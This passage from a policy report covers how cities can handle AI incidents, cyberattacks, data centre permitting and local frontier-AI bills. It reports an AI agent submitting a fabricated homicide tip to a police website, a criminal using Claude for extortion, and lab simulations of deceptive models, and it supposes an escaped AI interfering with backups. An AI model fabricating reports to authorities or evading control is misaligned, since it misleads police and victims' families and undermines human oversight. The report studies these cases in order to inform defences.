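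Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. Police then searched the site's records and found it. Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several similar cases, some of them on federal, state and local government websites. It describes their real-world impact as minimal and doesn't name the organisations. Police called the delay unacceptable, and police officials met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

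The police already had the tip, but they had no particular reason to look for it, and they may not have been able to tell from the text alone that a machine wrote it. A weekly check of a random sample of rejected tips might have found it. Such a check is worth doing anyway, because a filter for false tips will sometimes reject a real one. Recording each visitor's network address would make automated submissions easier to spot, but it could scare off witnesses who need to stay anonymous.

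Whether a legal duty to notify the police would have helped depends on when the deadline began. If a company had 72 hours from learning of a false submission but took 78 days to notice it, the police could still have waited 81 days. The duty would also need to require companies to check for false submissions. A company that runs a model on live websites can log every form the model submits and have someone read the log the same day.

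An earlier warning would have changed little in this case because no detective saw the tip. If it had got past the filter, detectives might have spent weeks on it or questioned the victim's family again, and a prompt call from Anthropic could have stopped them.

San José's definitions, which it based on those of the AI Incident Database, might exclude this event. They count a near miss only if something other than a purpose-built safeguard prevented the harm, and a spam filter on a tip site is arguably such a safeguard. A city should record these cases anyway, because the next false tip may be more convincing.

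### Where a local report can go

Some incidents need a response from a body with power over the developer. The existing channels accept quite different things.

| Channel | Who reports | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers of the largest models must, and members of the public may | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury |
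| National regulators under the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, and the cities that use them | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harms and near harms |

California's channel opened in January 2026 under SB 53, a state law on frontier AI. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Philadelphia tip injured nobody and wouldn't have qualified even if it had been made in California. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so a city may never learn that a developer has reported a problem with a model the city uses.

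The EU's duty to report incidents fits ordinary municipal harms better. If a benefits system discriminated unlawfully, the city would have to tell the provider and then the regulator. The provider would generally have 15 days to report, or ten after a death and two after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the duty covers high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed those rules, so cities can't rely on it for most of their AI uses before December 2027.

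Cities can learn about AI failures elsewhere from public databases, but these databases have no power to require fixes. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that draws largely on news coverage. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and concerns laboratory simulations in which no real-world harm occurred. The number of such entries is therefore a poor measure of how often AI hurts people, and a small town's faulty benefits tool probably won't appear unless a reporter writes about it.

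In the United States, many AI incident reports have no obvious recipient. If a city in Ohio finds that its software wrongly rejects disabled applicants, a civil-rights agency may take up the discrimination, but no national body collects reports of the technical fault and warns other buyers. The federal government is still working out what to do about such incidents. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, was still "sketching the problem space". The FRONTIER Act could also stop cities from imposing their own reporting duties on developers.

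Cities could record some AI incidents themselves. The GovAI Coalition already lists knowledge sharing among its aims, and it could keep a shared record of faults by product and version. If one member found that an update had broken a translation tool, the others could switch theirs off the same day. Contracts can also require the vendor to warn every customer. The shared record would need an editor, though, and funding for that position.

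### What an attack costs a city

Criminals attack cities because cities hold personal data, run essential services and often use old software. In a ransomware attack, they encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. They often also steal copies and threaten to publish them.

| City | Attack | Effect | Cost and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | May 2019 | Staff lost email, and property sales stalled | About $18 million, including lost revenue |
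| Hackney, London | October 2020 | Residents waited for benefits and housing services | More than £12 million, with some services disrupted into 2022 |
| Dallas | May 2023 | Emergency dispatchers had to work by hand | $8.5 million approved, and about six weeks to restore nearly everything |
| St. Paul, Minnesota | July 2025 | Online payments stopped, and the National Guard came to help | About 3,500 employees reset their passwords in person |

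Baltimore's attackers had asked for about $76,000, less than the city lost by refusing to pay. But a city that pays still has to rebuild its systems and can't be sure that the criminals will delete what they stole.

An attack on one supplier can affect many governments at once. In August 2025, criminals attacked Miljödata, a Swedish company that supplied personnel software to most of the country's municipalities. The attack disrupted about 200 of them.

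None of these attacks is known to have depended on AI. The evidence that AI is changing attacks comes mostly from AI companies and security firms. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to break into and extort at least 17 organisations, including government bodies and emergency services. In February 2026 the security firm Gambit reported that a hacker had used Claude against Mexican agencies, including Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility, though some of the agencies it named denied a breach. Nobody knows what share of attacks on cities now involves AI, because victims seldom learn how the attackers worked.

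AI could have a large effect on small towns even if it enables no new kinds of attack. Suppose attacking a small town takes $5,000 worth of a criminal's time and has a 5% chance of producing a $50,000 ransom. The expected return is $2,500, less than the time is worth, so the criminal looks for a richer victim. If AI cuts the work to $500, the same town becomes worth attacking.

American local governments have lost some of their shared protection against cyberattacks. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) used to give them free threat warnings and help during attacks. The federal government cut about $10 million of its funding in March 2025 and ended its support that September. The original authorisation for a $1 billion federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity also expired that September. MS-ISAC now charges for membership. A large city can afford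 the fee, but a town with one part-time technician may drop out, and the remaining members would then stop hearing about attacks on that town.

### Preparing for the next attack

When software companies publish fixes, attackers study them to find the flaws in machines that haven't been updated. AI speeds up that work, so waiting a month between updates is now riskier. A city should start with equipment that can be reached from the internet and with flaws that the federal government lists as already used by attackers. Hurried updates can break systems, so staff should test each one on a few machines first and know how to undo it. Requiring a second proof of identity at login is at least as important as patching, because many attackers use stolen passwords.

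**Working offline.** Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, argue that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than its operators can guard against the risks. A water utility that lets AI adjust its pumps should have staff run them by hand every few months, starting before the people who know how retire. A city needs a backup copy that attackers can't reach from its network, and it can only find out whether a backup works by restoring something from it. San José's plan includes a printed contact list in case the system holding the electronic one fails.

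**Call-back checks.** In 2025 Baltimore's inspector general reported that a fraudster posing as a vendor had changed the vendor's bank details and received about $1.5 million from the city, which recovered less than half. The scheme worked without a cloned voice, but one would make similar fraud more persuasive. When someone asks staff to change bank details, make an urgent transfer or reset a password, staff should hang up and call a number already on file. A second employee should approve the change. The rule must also cover calls from the mayor, who should say so publicly because clerks are unlikely to hang up on their boss without permission.

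Emergency dispatchers can't use the same rule, because a delay could kill someone. When a caller reports a shooting at a house, a dispatcher can still check whether the call came in on an ordinary line with no location attached, try to phone the household, and tell officers that the report is unconfirmed. Officers who know this may be less likely to go in with guns drawn.

San José's plan requires a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented emergency, at least once a year. A useful one could fit into a morning. The finance office could get a call at nine in the mayor's voice asking for a transfer, the dispatch screens could go blank at half past, and a fake video could appear at ten showing the police chief telling people to leave the city. The organiser should time how long staff take to reach someone who can shut down a system, and check whether they can post a correction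 without the city's website. If everyone succeeds, next year's exercise should be harder.

**Wastewater testing.** AI could also help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, which a city might first detect by testing its sewage. Treatment-plant staff collect a sample, a laboratory looks for genetic traces of viruses, and health officials compare the results with earlier ones. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London sewage and offered extra vaccine doses to all the city's children aged one to nine.

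Standard tests find only the pathogens they are designed to detect. Sequencing all the genetic material in a wastewater sample might reveal an unfamiliar virus, but probably only after many people have caught it. Detection also helps only if somebody has decided beforehand who gets the result and what they will do. The EU's 2024 wastewater directive requires member states to organise health monitoring of wastewater. In the United States, the national wastewater monitoring programme relies on federal money, and in 2025 the White House proposed cutting its funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

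### How far resilience can go

Most of these preparations work whether or not the attacker used AI. This is a large part of the case for resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as only one of many defences. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly AI capabilities improve, which would give cities some time to prepare.

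Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. In one of its examples, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud. It is therefore better to stop the fraud later, with email filters and, in a city's case, a clerk who phones the vendor before paying.

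Interest in resilience has grown. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, though the foundation's original announcement divided that sum between resilience and health research. At the local level, resilience still looks neglected. The federal government stopped funding MS-ISAC to save about $10 million a year, roughly half of what the attack on Baltimore alone cost.

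People who worry most about advanced AI argue that resilience can't contain the worst outcomes. Recovery depends on survivors, working institutions and help from unaffected places. St. Paul could call in the National Guard because the rest of Minnesota had not been hit. An engineered pandemic might spread everywhere before sewage testing detected it. An AI system that had escaped human control could look for backups and interfere with them, unlike a flood or an ordinary computer fault. Societies also tend to build resilience by learning from smaller failures, which may not happen before a catastrophe.

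Kapoor and colleagues can answer that they never proposed resilience as the only defence, and that slow adoption makes a sudden catastrophe less likely. The second point is weaker because, although a hospital may take years to adopt a new AI system, a criminal can use one without anyone's approval, and a system acting on its own wouldn't need approval either. Resilience can also reduce the harm from some disasters it doesn't prevent. A city that detects an outbreak a week earlier may save many lives even if it can't stop the spread.

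Ransomware is reason enough for a council to pay for tested backups and call-back checks, whichever side it takes in the disagreement about superintelligence. But a council that finds the reply convincing will also want some influence over what AI companies build, which spending on backups won't provide.

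## Using planning powers over data centres

Local governments' most direct power over AI companies is their control over land use. Companies train and run frontier AI in data centres, which are buildings full of computer chips. The largest campuses need about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly what 800,000 American homes use on average. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies campuses in Texas, Indiana and Georgia as the sites behind models such as GPT-6. Developers need many permissions to build a campus, and local bodies grant several of them.

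### Where a council can refuse, delay or attach conditions

The order varies between states, but a large American project usually goes through these stages:

| Stage | Who usually decides | What the council can do |
|---|---|---|
| Site search | The developer and city staff, often under a non-disclosure agreement | Forbid staff to sign one |
| Sale of public land, or annexation into the city | Council | Refuse for almost any reason |
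| Rezoning | Council, after a public hearing | Refuse, delay or negotiate |
| Special-use permit | Zoning board or council | Attach conditions, or refuse if the project fails the test in the ordinance |
| Water, sewer and power | City utility, private utility or state regulator | Limit supply, if the city owns the utility |
| Tax relief | Council, county or state | Refuse the city's own share |
| Air and water-discharge permits | Mostly the state | Object, and sometimes appeal |
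| Building permit | City staff | Very little, because staff must issue it if the plans follow the rules |

A council has the most freedom in the early stages of a project, when it may not know who the developer is or even that the project exists. If the land is already zoned for industry, the developer can sometimes apply directly for a building permit. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new data centres in March 2026, but it had already approved a large site for the company Nebius. Two residents are suing the city and the company, according to WBHM (2026), a local radio station.

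### What Birmingham's ordinance requires

Birmingham used its six-month pause to write rules, which the council passed in June by 6 votes to 3, BirminghamWatch reports. The strictest apply to "hyperscale" data centres. WBHM's *Data Center Dilemma* (2026) explains that these are larger than 200,000 square feet, use more than 30 megawatts, or both. They must meet 20 conditions, including the following:

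| Condition | Harm it addresses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling that recycles its water, and proof that the water system has capacity | Strain on the water supply | The rules don't say how the city will check actual use |
| No gas or diesel generators for routine power | Fumes from turbines | Fuel cells are allowed, and most of them run on natural gas |
| Noise studies before and after construction | A constant hum from fans and generators | A fan can get louder years after the second study |
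| At least 500 feet from residential districts | Noise, lights and traffic | Low-pitched noise can carry further than that |
| A new review if the site's size, power or water use grows beyond what the city approved | Unannounced expansion | Somebody has to notice the growth |

City of Birmingham (2026), an April draft of the ordinance, also required a special exception for hyperscale sites in some districts. To grant one, the zoning board had to find that the site wouldn't disturb public health, safety or welfare, usually after hearing from residents. The final version drops this step for projects that meet all 20 conditions. This gives developers more certainty, but it leaves neighbours with only a certified letter, sent to those who own property within 500 feet. A fixed list of conditions also can't address harms that its drafters didn't foresee.

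A resident can test the ordinance by comparing a site's first year of water and power use with the forecasts in its application. If the city doesn't have those figures, it isn't enforcing the limits.

### Moratoria, money and disclosure

A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes moratoriums ranging from six months in Harpersville, Alabama, to more than five years in Independence County, Arkansas, where officials cited a limited water supply. Neither place had received a data centre proposal. The Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a moratorium of almost three years didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but it suggested that courts should be more sceptical of any lasting over a year.

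A moratorium on data centres is useful only if the city acts during it. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) recommends gathering data and making projects more transparent. If the council drafts no rules in that time, the same weak zoning code will be in force when the developer returns.

Councils can also vary the rules by size. A draft by DeKalb County (2026), in Georgia, would allow minor and medium data centres in industrial zones without a special permit. In Maryland, Montgomery County has considered an amendment that would ban cooling with drinking water and apply to any project that does not yet have a building permit. This would include projects already in the planning stage, which a rule for new applications would miss.

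Refusing tax relief is simpler. If the assessor values a campus at $5 billion and the property tax is 1%, the site owes $50 million a year. Exempting half of that for ten years would cost $250 million. But a council can't withdraw relief that the state grants, such as the 20-year Texas sales-tax exemption that Mesa (2026) describes in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*.

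In a community-benefit agreement, the developer promises benefits such as payments to nearby neighbourhoods in return for local support. The contract should set a penalty for each broken promise, and the city should sign it before voting on rezoning, because the developer has little reason to bargain afterwards. The city should also require the developer to disclose who will use the site and how much power it will need at full size. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google have started to drop non-disclosure agreements.

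### Tucson refuses and Memphis builds

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against annexing the site of Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data centre planned on 290 acres outside the city. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, needed annexation to get city water. Because Pima County had already agreed to sell and rezone the land, Beale kept the site and redesigned the project to use air cooling, so it could go ahead without city water. That December, state regulators approved a contract to supply it with 286 megawatts of power.

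Memphis, Tennessee, had less chance to refuse when xAI announced in June 2024 that it would put its Colossus supercomputer in an empty factory there. The land was already industrial, so the council had no rezoning to vote on, and the computer was running within months. By spring 2025 environmental lawyers had counted up to 35 gas turbines at the site, none with an air permit. Residents of nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods objected. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines. For its next site, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators approved 41 of them in March 2026.

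The Memphis council set aside a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI for neighbourhoods near the site. Birmingham's proposed rules would have done more about the turbines. City of Birmingham's *Proposed Data Center Regulations* (2026), a slide presentation, uses Colossus as its example of a project that the city would not permit, because of its gas turbines and open-loop cooling. Such rules protect a city only if it passes them before a company finds an empty factory to use.

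### How many projects local opposition has stopped

Published counts of local data centre restrictions differ by a factor of ten or more because they measure different things. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counts every town, city and county that has passed a moratorium or ban. Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*, by an investor who built a tracker with Claude, counts only active moratoria. Ortiz's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counts at least 26 measures in California since June, including proposals.

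Data Center Watch counts data centre projects that it says local opposition has blocked or delayed. It belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026). It sells its full reports, and its free summary, *Q1 2026* (2026), adds blocked and delayed projects together and doesn't explain how it decides that local opposition caused a delay. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. The tracking company Relae counts only cancellations after community pushback, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports its figures for the third quarter.

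SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data about the industry, checked whether each moratorium would delay a project. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* summarises the result.

| Source | What it counts | Figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC 10 News San Diego | Places that have passed a moratorium or ban | Nearly 500 by October |
| Interconnected | Active moratoria | 55 in April, 183 by August |
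| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed | 75 worth $130 billion in the first quarter, 45 worth $68 billion in the second |
| Relae | Projects cancelled | 16 worth $64 billion in the third quarter, up from 7 a year earlier |
| SemiAnalysis | Capacity that local moratoria are likely to delay | 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts in the affected areas |

Relae's 16 cancellations are the best evidence that local governments can stop individual projects. Seven followed formal denials, four followed zoning bans, and in the other five the developer withdrew. The dollar values are harder to use because a gigawatt of AI data centre costs very roughly $10 billion without the chips and $50 billion with them, so $64 billion could cover anything from about 1.3 to 6.4 gigawatts.

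Many projects are also late for other reasons. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the widely repeated claim in its title to an article about shortages of electrical parts.

The SemiAnalysis estimate is the most relevant to the pace of AI because it is about what will be built and when. Most moratoria did not cover a project's site, did not apply to the permit it needed, or did not affect its timetable. For comparison, the firm expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. The estimate leaves out Texas's pause on permits and projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

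### Losing one site in ten

Suppose a developer plans to open ten one-gigawatt sites on January 1, 2028, and a county refuses permission for one of them. The developer may lose that site for good, or it may find a replacement in another county and open it six months late.

| Outcome | Gigawatts, January to June 2028 | Gigawatts from July 2028 | Gigawatt-years, 2028 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 10 | 10 | 30 |
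| Moved, six months late | 9 | 10 | 29.5 |
| Lost for good | 9 | 9 | 27 |

The outright loss costs 10% of the developer's computing over three years, and the move costs less than 2%.

The effect on frontier AI would probably be smaller still. With nine sites left, the developer would give its most important training run the space it needs and cut something less valuable, such as a free service. It could also install the missing site's chips elsewhere. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think chips may replace buildings and power as the main shortage in 2027 or 2028. If so, an extra building would add little.

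If a company's computing capacity doubles every year, having 10% less than planned puts it about eight weeks behind. If counties kept refusing one site in ten, the delay would stay at about eight weeks. Refusals would have to remove half the company's planned capacity to set it back a full year.

### Reasons that courts accept

Since *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), American courts have let cities restrict how people use land to protect public health, safety and welfare. Noise, traffic and water use are clearly valid grounds. A moratorium proposed by the City of Savannah, Georgia, cites air pollution, heavy trucks and the lack of any zoning standards for large data centres, all reasons a judge would find familiar.

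A council that refuses a special-use permit because the site might be used to train dangerous AI is in a much weaker position. The permit board has to apply the test in the ordinance to evidence about this site, and the danger from a model doesn't depend on which county its chips are in. The developer's lawyers would also search the record for other motives. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for councils that want to stop or slow data centres, calls the buildout a corporate "power grab". A council that copied this phrase into its official findings would give those lawyers evidence of such a motive.

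Permit conditions have a similar limit. Under *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), when a government demands land or money in exchange for a permit, the demand must be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A city can ask a developer to pay for a water main that the site needs, but a payment towards AI safety research would be hard to justify. Councils have more freedom over things they don't have to give, such as annexation, public land and tax relief, so those are better tools for a council with wider concerns about AI.

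Some cities can't ban data centres outright. A Birmingham official told the council that the city must allow every legal land use somewhere within its limits, according to Alabama Political Reporter (2026). According to the city's presentation, Birmingham also can't add its own rules where the state already regulates, and a developer could use that argument against the cooling requirement. Other states give local governments more discretion, and a county in Kentucky has permanently banned data centres.

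Higher levels of government can also overrule a refusal or prevent one. A 2025 West Virginia law stops cities and counties from applying zoning, noise and lighting rules to data centres the state has certified as "high impact". In England, a district council refused a data centre at Abbots Langley, near London, and a government minister approved it on appeal in May 2025. The US government is offering developers some of its own land, where local zoning generally doesn't apply.

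### Whether many refusals could add up

Almost 500 American local governments have passed a moratorium or ban on data centres, a little over 1% of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships. These restrictions probably cover a larger share of usable sites, since few places have enough spare power, but developers still have many alternatives.

Local refusals spread, which makes it harder for developers to move projects elsewhere. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in the neighbouring city of Hermantown, Minnesota. In November 2026 voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans, according to Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). Timing also matters, because builders haven't started on most of the 62.2 gigawatts of American capacity that Barkin and colleagues expect to be added in 2028.

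Even so, scattered local refusals are unlikely to remove close to half of that. They are more likely to matter by changing state policy. In August 2026, after rural communities in Texas had been fighting projects, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections, and on September 21 he stopped their environmental permits. Barkin and colleagues called a long freeze there the biggest risk to their national forecast, because Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the capacity due in 2028. They had earlier estimated that local moratoria threatened to delay only 1.5 gigawatts nationwide.

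The Texas freeze lasted about eight weeks. Abbott lost the election on November 3, and the state was issuing permits again by November 16. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, wants a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents, according to *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026). The legislative session runs from January to the end of May. If the moratorium lasts until then, it will probably delay more computing power than all the local moratoriums together.

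In 2022 a party opposed to a huge Meta data centre won the local election in the Dutch municipality of Zeewolde, and Meta dropped the project that summer. The national government has since restricted new hyperscale sites to two areas.

Most of these governments want cheaper electricity, more tax revenue or quieter neighbourhoods, and a company can pay for those. Barkin and colleagues worry less about candidates who only want conditions on data centres, because a developer can fund a grid upgrade or change its cooling and then build. A rule that seriously slowed frontier AI would have to limit total data centre capacity across many states, which councils have no power to do.

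### Where refused projects go

Refusals can push data centres to places with weaker oversight, such as Texas counties, which have very little zoning power. If a city with noise inspectors and a strong water department turns a project away, the project may go to a rural county with neither. Residents there may get the same turbines without a noise study, and the city loses the tax revenue and any chance to set conditions. Some projects may go abroad, perhaps to the Gulf states, where residents have little say and an American government would find it harder to inspect a site or protect a model from theft.

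This is a good argument against refusing a project that would meet strict local conditions. It is weaker when the project would do serious local damage, because a council's first duty is to its own residents. A refusal can also improve a project, and Tucson's led to a design that needs no city water. The argument also depends on rules elsewhere staying lenient. Neighbouring councils could agree on the same minimum rules for water, noise and generators, so that a developer could not get looser ones by moving to the next county.

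Where a data centre is located within the United States makes little difference to frontier risk. A law that requires a developer to test its models can apply wherever the chips are, so a developer can't avoid it by moving a data centre to another county. Moving abroad could matter more, but the federal government, unlike any council, controls exports of the most advanced chips and can set terms for overseas sites.

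## Local laws aimed at the most advanced AI systems

A council that can refuse a data centre has much less say over the AI models companies train there. Two American councils tried to regulate such models anyway in the autumn of 2026. New York City's council considered bills to keep untested AI off the local market, and the council of Bloomington, Indiana, a university city of about 80,000 people, voted to ban superintelligence.

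### New York City's bills

Council speaker Julie Menin unveiled her package on September 25, 2026, the month in which Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the industry. Gioino reports that Menin presented it as a case study in what cities should do when the federal government fails to act. The council considered ten bills in all. These four would put the most pressure on AI companies:

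| Bill | What it would do | How it might reduce frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Intro 2602 | Ban marketing, selling or deploying an AI model in the city without outside validation and a "kill switch" | A validator could find a dangerous flaw before the public gets the model |
| Intro 2600 | Let people sue an AI company for foreseeable harm when someone exploits its poor safeguards | Weak safeguards would cost the company money |
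| Intro 2603 | Require disclosures about AI tools and ban false or misleading safety claims | A company couldn't advertise safety work it hasn't done |
| Intro 2605 | Pay whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers | Insiders would have a reason to report what the city can't see |

The others deal with subjects such as incident reports, chatbots, deepfakes and emergency planning.

Intro 2602 has the widest reach. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion piece in a New York startup publication, says that validators would assess a model's data quality, bias, decision outputs, privacy and security. The package followed warnings about human extinction, but that list doesn't mention whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade its developer's control. The city's cybersecurity agency, Cyber Command, could add those tests. Otherwise,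 a dangerous model with low bias and good privacy protection might pass.

The penalty for both the business and the validator is $25,000 per instance. Menin has said that the city would count each AI agent in a swarm separately, so a company running 1,000 unvalidated agents could owe $25 million.

The bill is less clear about who else would owe it. It forbids anyone to "deploy" an unvalidated model, and AlleyWatch asks whether that includes a Brooklyn accounting firm that uses an AI assistant. Such a firm can't inspect the model, let alone certify it. The council could solve this by borrowing the definition in a frontier-AI bill published by the New York State Senate, where to deploy a model means to make it available to a third party. Under that definition, the developer deploys the assistant and the accounting firm only uses it.

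Intro 2600 concerns "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Suppose a fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to imitate a bank's messages and cheats a pensioner in Queens out of $30,000. She might never find him, and under ordinary negligence law the AI company could argue that his crime, rather than its product, caused her loss. The bill would let her sue the company if the harm was foreseeable and its safeguards were unreasonably weak, though she would still have to prove which chatbot he used. Such lawsuits could make companies more careful about fraud, but they would do little to deter a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns and many of the people entitled to sue might be dead.

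The size of a whistleblower's payment depends on how the city counts violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. At 30%, an engineer who reported a single $25,000 violation would get $7,500, a small reward for risking a job at an AI company. If the city counted a separate violation for each of 1,000 agents, she would get $7.5 million for the same report.

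Business groups objected to most of this. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) wrote on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Intro 2602 amounts to a pre-deployment approval system and treats low-risk tools like high-risk ones. The Chamber also opposed the lawsuits and the whistleblower payments, but supported emergency planning and protection for employees who report safety concerns in good faith. The council could probably pass those last two parts with little resistance.

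None of the four bills in the table appears to have passed by early December. The council can pass a bill faster when its members agree, as they did on surveillance pricing.

### What the companies told the council

All 51 members of the New York City Council met as a Committee of the Whole on October 5, for the first time since 2022, to hold a hearing on AI oversight. The city called it the first such hearing in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). That can only be true if the claim is limited to cities, because Congress has held hearings on AI for years.

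The council had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI), but four of the companies sent other staff instead. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, and policy officials from OpenAI, Google and Meta. SpaceXAI responded to a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone, and the ABC News account of the company panel names only the other four firms. The council has little power to force an absent executive to attend, because a New York subpoena generally can't compel someone outside the state.

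According to AlleyWatch, the company representatives were to testify under oath. They told the council that their systems already improve people's lives and that they take safety seriously, and they were open to some of the council's proposals. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture. Coxon thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, which he said could end in human extinction.

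Menin asked the company panel to estimate the chance of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called her answer "flippant at best".

The rest of Dwyer's answer was more useful than a percentage, which would have been one person's guess that nobody could check. She said companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans can keep them under control. The council could ask OpenAI for its written case for each new model and give it to independent experts. If OpenAI refused or had no such document, the public would know it was not meeting the standard its own representative had set.

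The hearing lasted just over ten hours and 106 people spoke, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts* by BetaNYC, a civic-technology group. Speakers averaged less than six minutes each. The published transcript is searchable, so anyone can compare what the companies said that day with what they do later.

### Bloomington's ban on superintelligence

Bloomington's council adopted a resolution on existential risk from AI, which placed no duty on any company. Councilmember Dave Rollo then proposed a binding law, Ordinance 2026-29, to prohibit the distribution and deployment of artificial superintelligence in the city. Inside INdiana Business' *Bloomington council approves restrictions on hypothetical artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the ordinance as a preventive public safety measure.

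Sandweiss (2026), in *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, reports that the ordinance covers only technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously. Before the final vote, the council adopted several amendments, partly to narrow the ordinance and to reassure people who use ordinary AI tools.

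A definition this narrow protects local businesses, but it could also let dangerous systems through. AI abilities are uneven, so a system could be far better than any human at breaking into computers but mediocre at other mental work, and its developer would argue that it isn't superintelligent. The developer could also have an employee approve each round of self-improvement, however superficially, and argue that the system doesn't improve itself autonomously. The ban applies to distributing and deploying a system, but many people who worry about losing control of AI expect the danger to begin in the laboratory, before release.

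The Bloomington Common Council voted 7–0 on November 4 to ban artificial superintelligence, with two of its nine members absent. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) calls the vote unanimous. Mayor Kerry Thomson announced on November 19 that she would not sign the ordinance, which counts as a veto under Indiana law. She feared that the ban would discourage researchers and investors, doubted that the city had the legal authority, and asked how it could enforce the ban without monitoring private digital activity (Askins, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, 2026). She also acknowledged that AI carries risks, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026).

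Rollo had answered the economic objection the evening before, saying that the ordinance was "emphatically not" about the AI that local businesses and Indiana University use. He also praised the university's emphasis on human oversight. His reading of the definition is fair, but an investor who sees only a headline about a city banning AI might not check the definition. After the veto, he called superintelligence "a deadly risk for everyone" and hoped to work with the mayor on a version she could sign.

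Her question about surveillance is harder to answer, especially for a council that voted in October to ban licence-plate readers. Members who don't want the city to record which cars pass a junction are unlikely to want it to record which programs people run at home.

The council could have tried to override the veto at its December 2 meeting. It needed six votes, one fewer than the ordinance had received in November. No override appears to have been reported, so the ordinance should not be treated as law.

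### State clauses that block local frontier rules

San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could not simply copy New York's package or Bloomington's ban. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, preempts any local law adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state defines a frontier developer by the amount of computing used to train its models.

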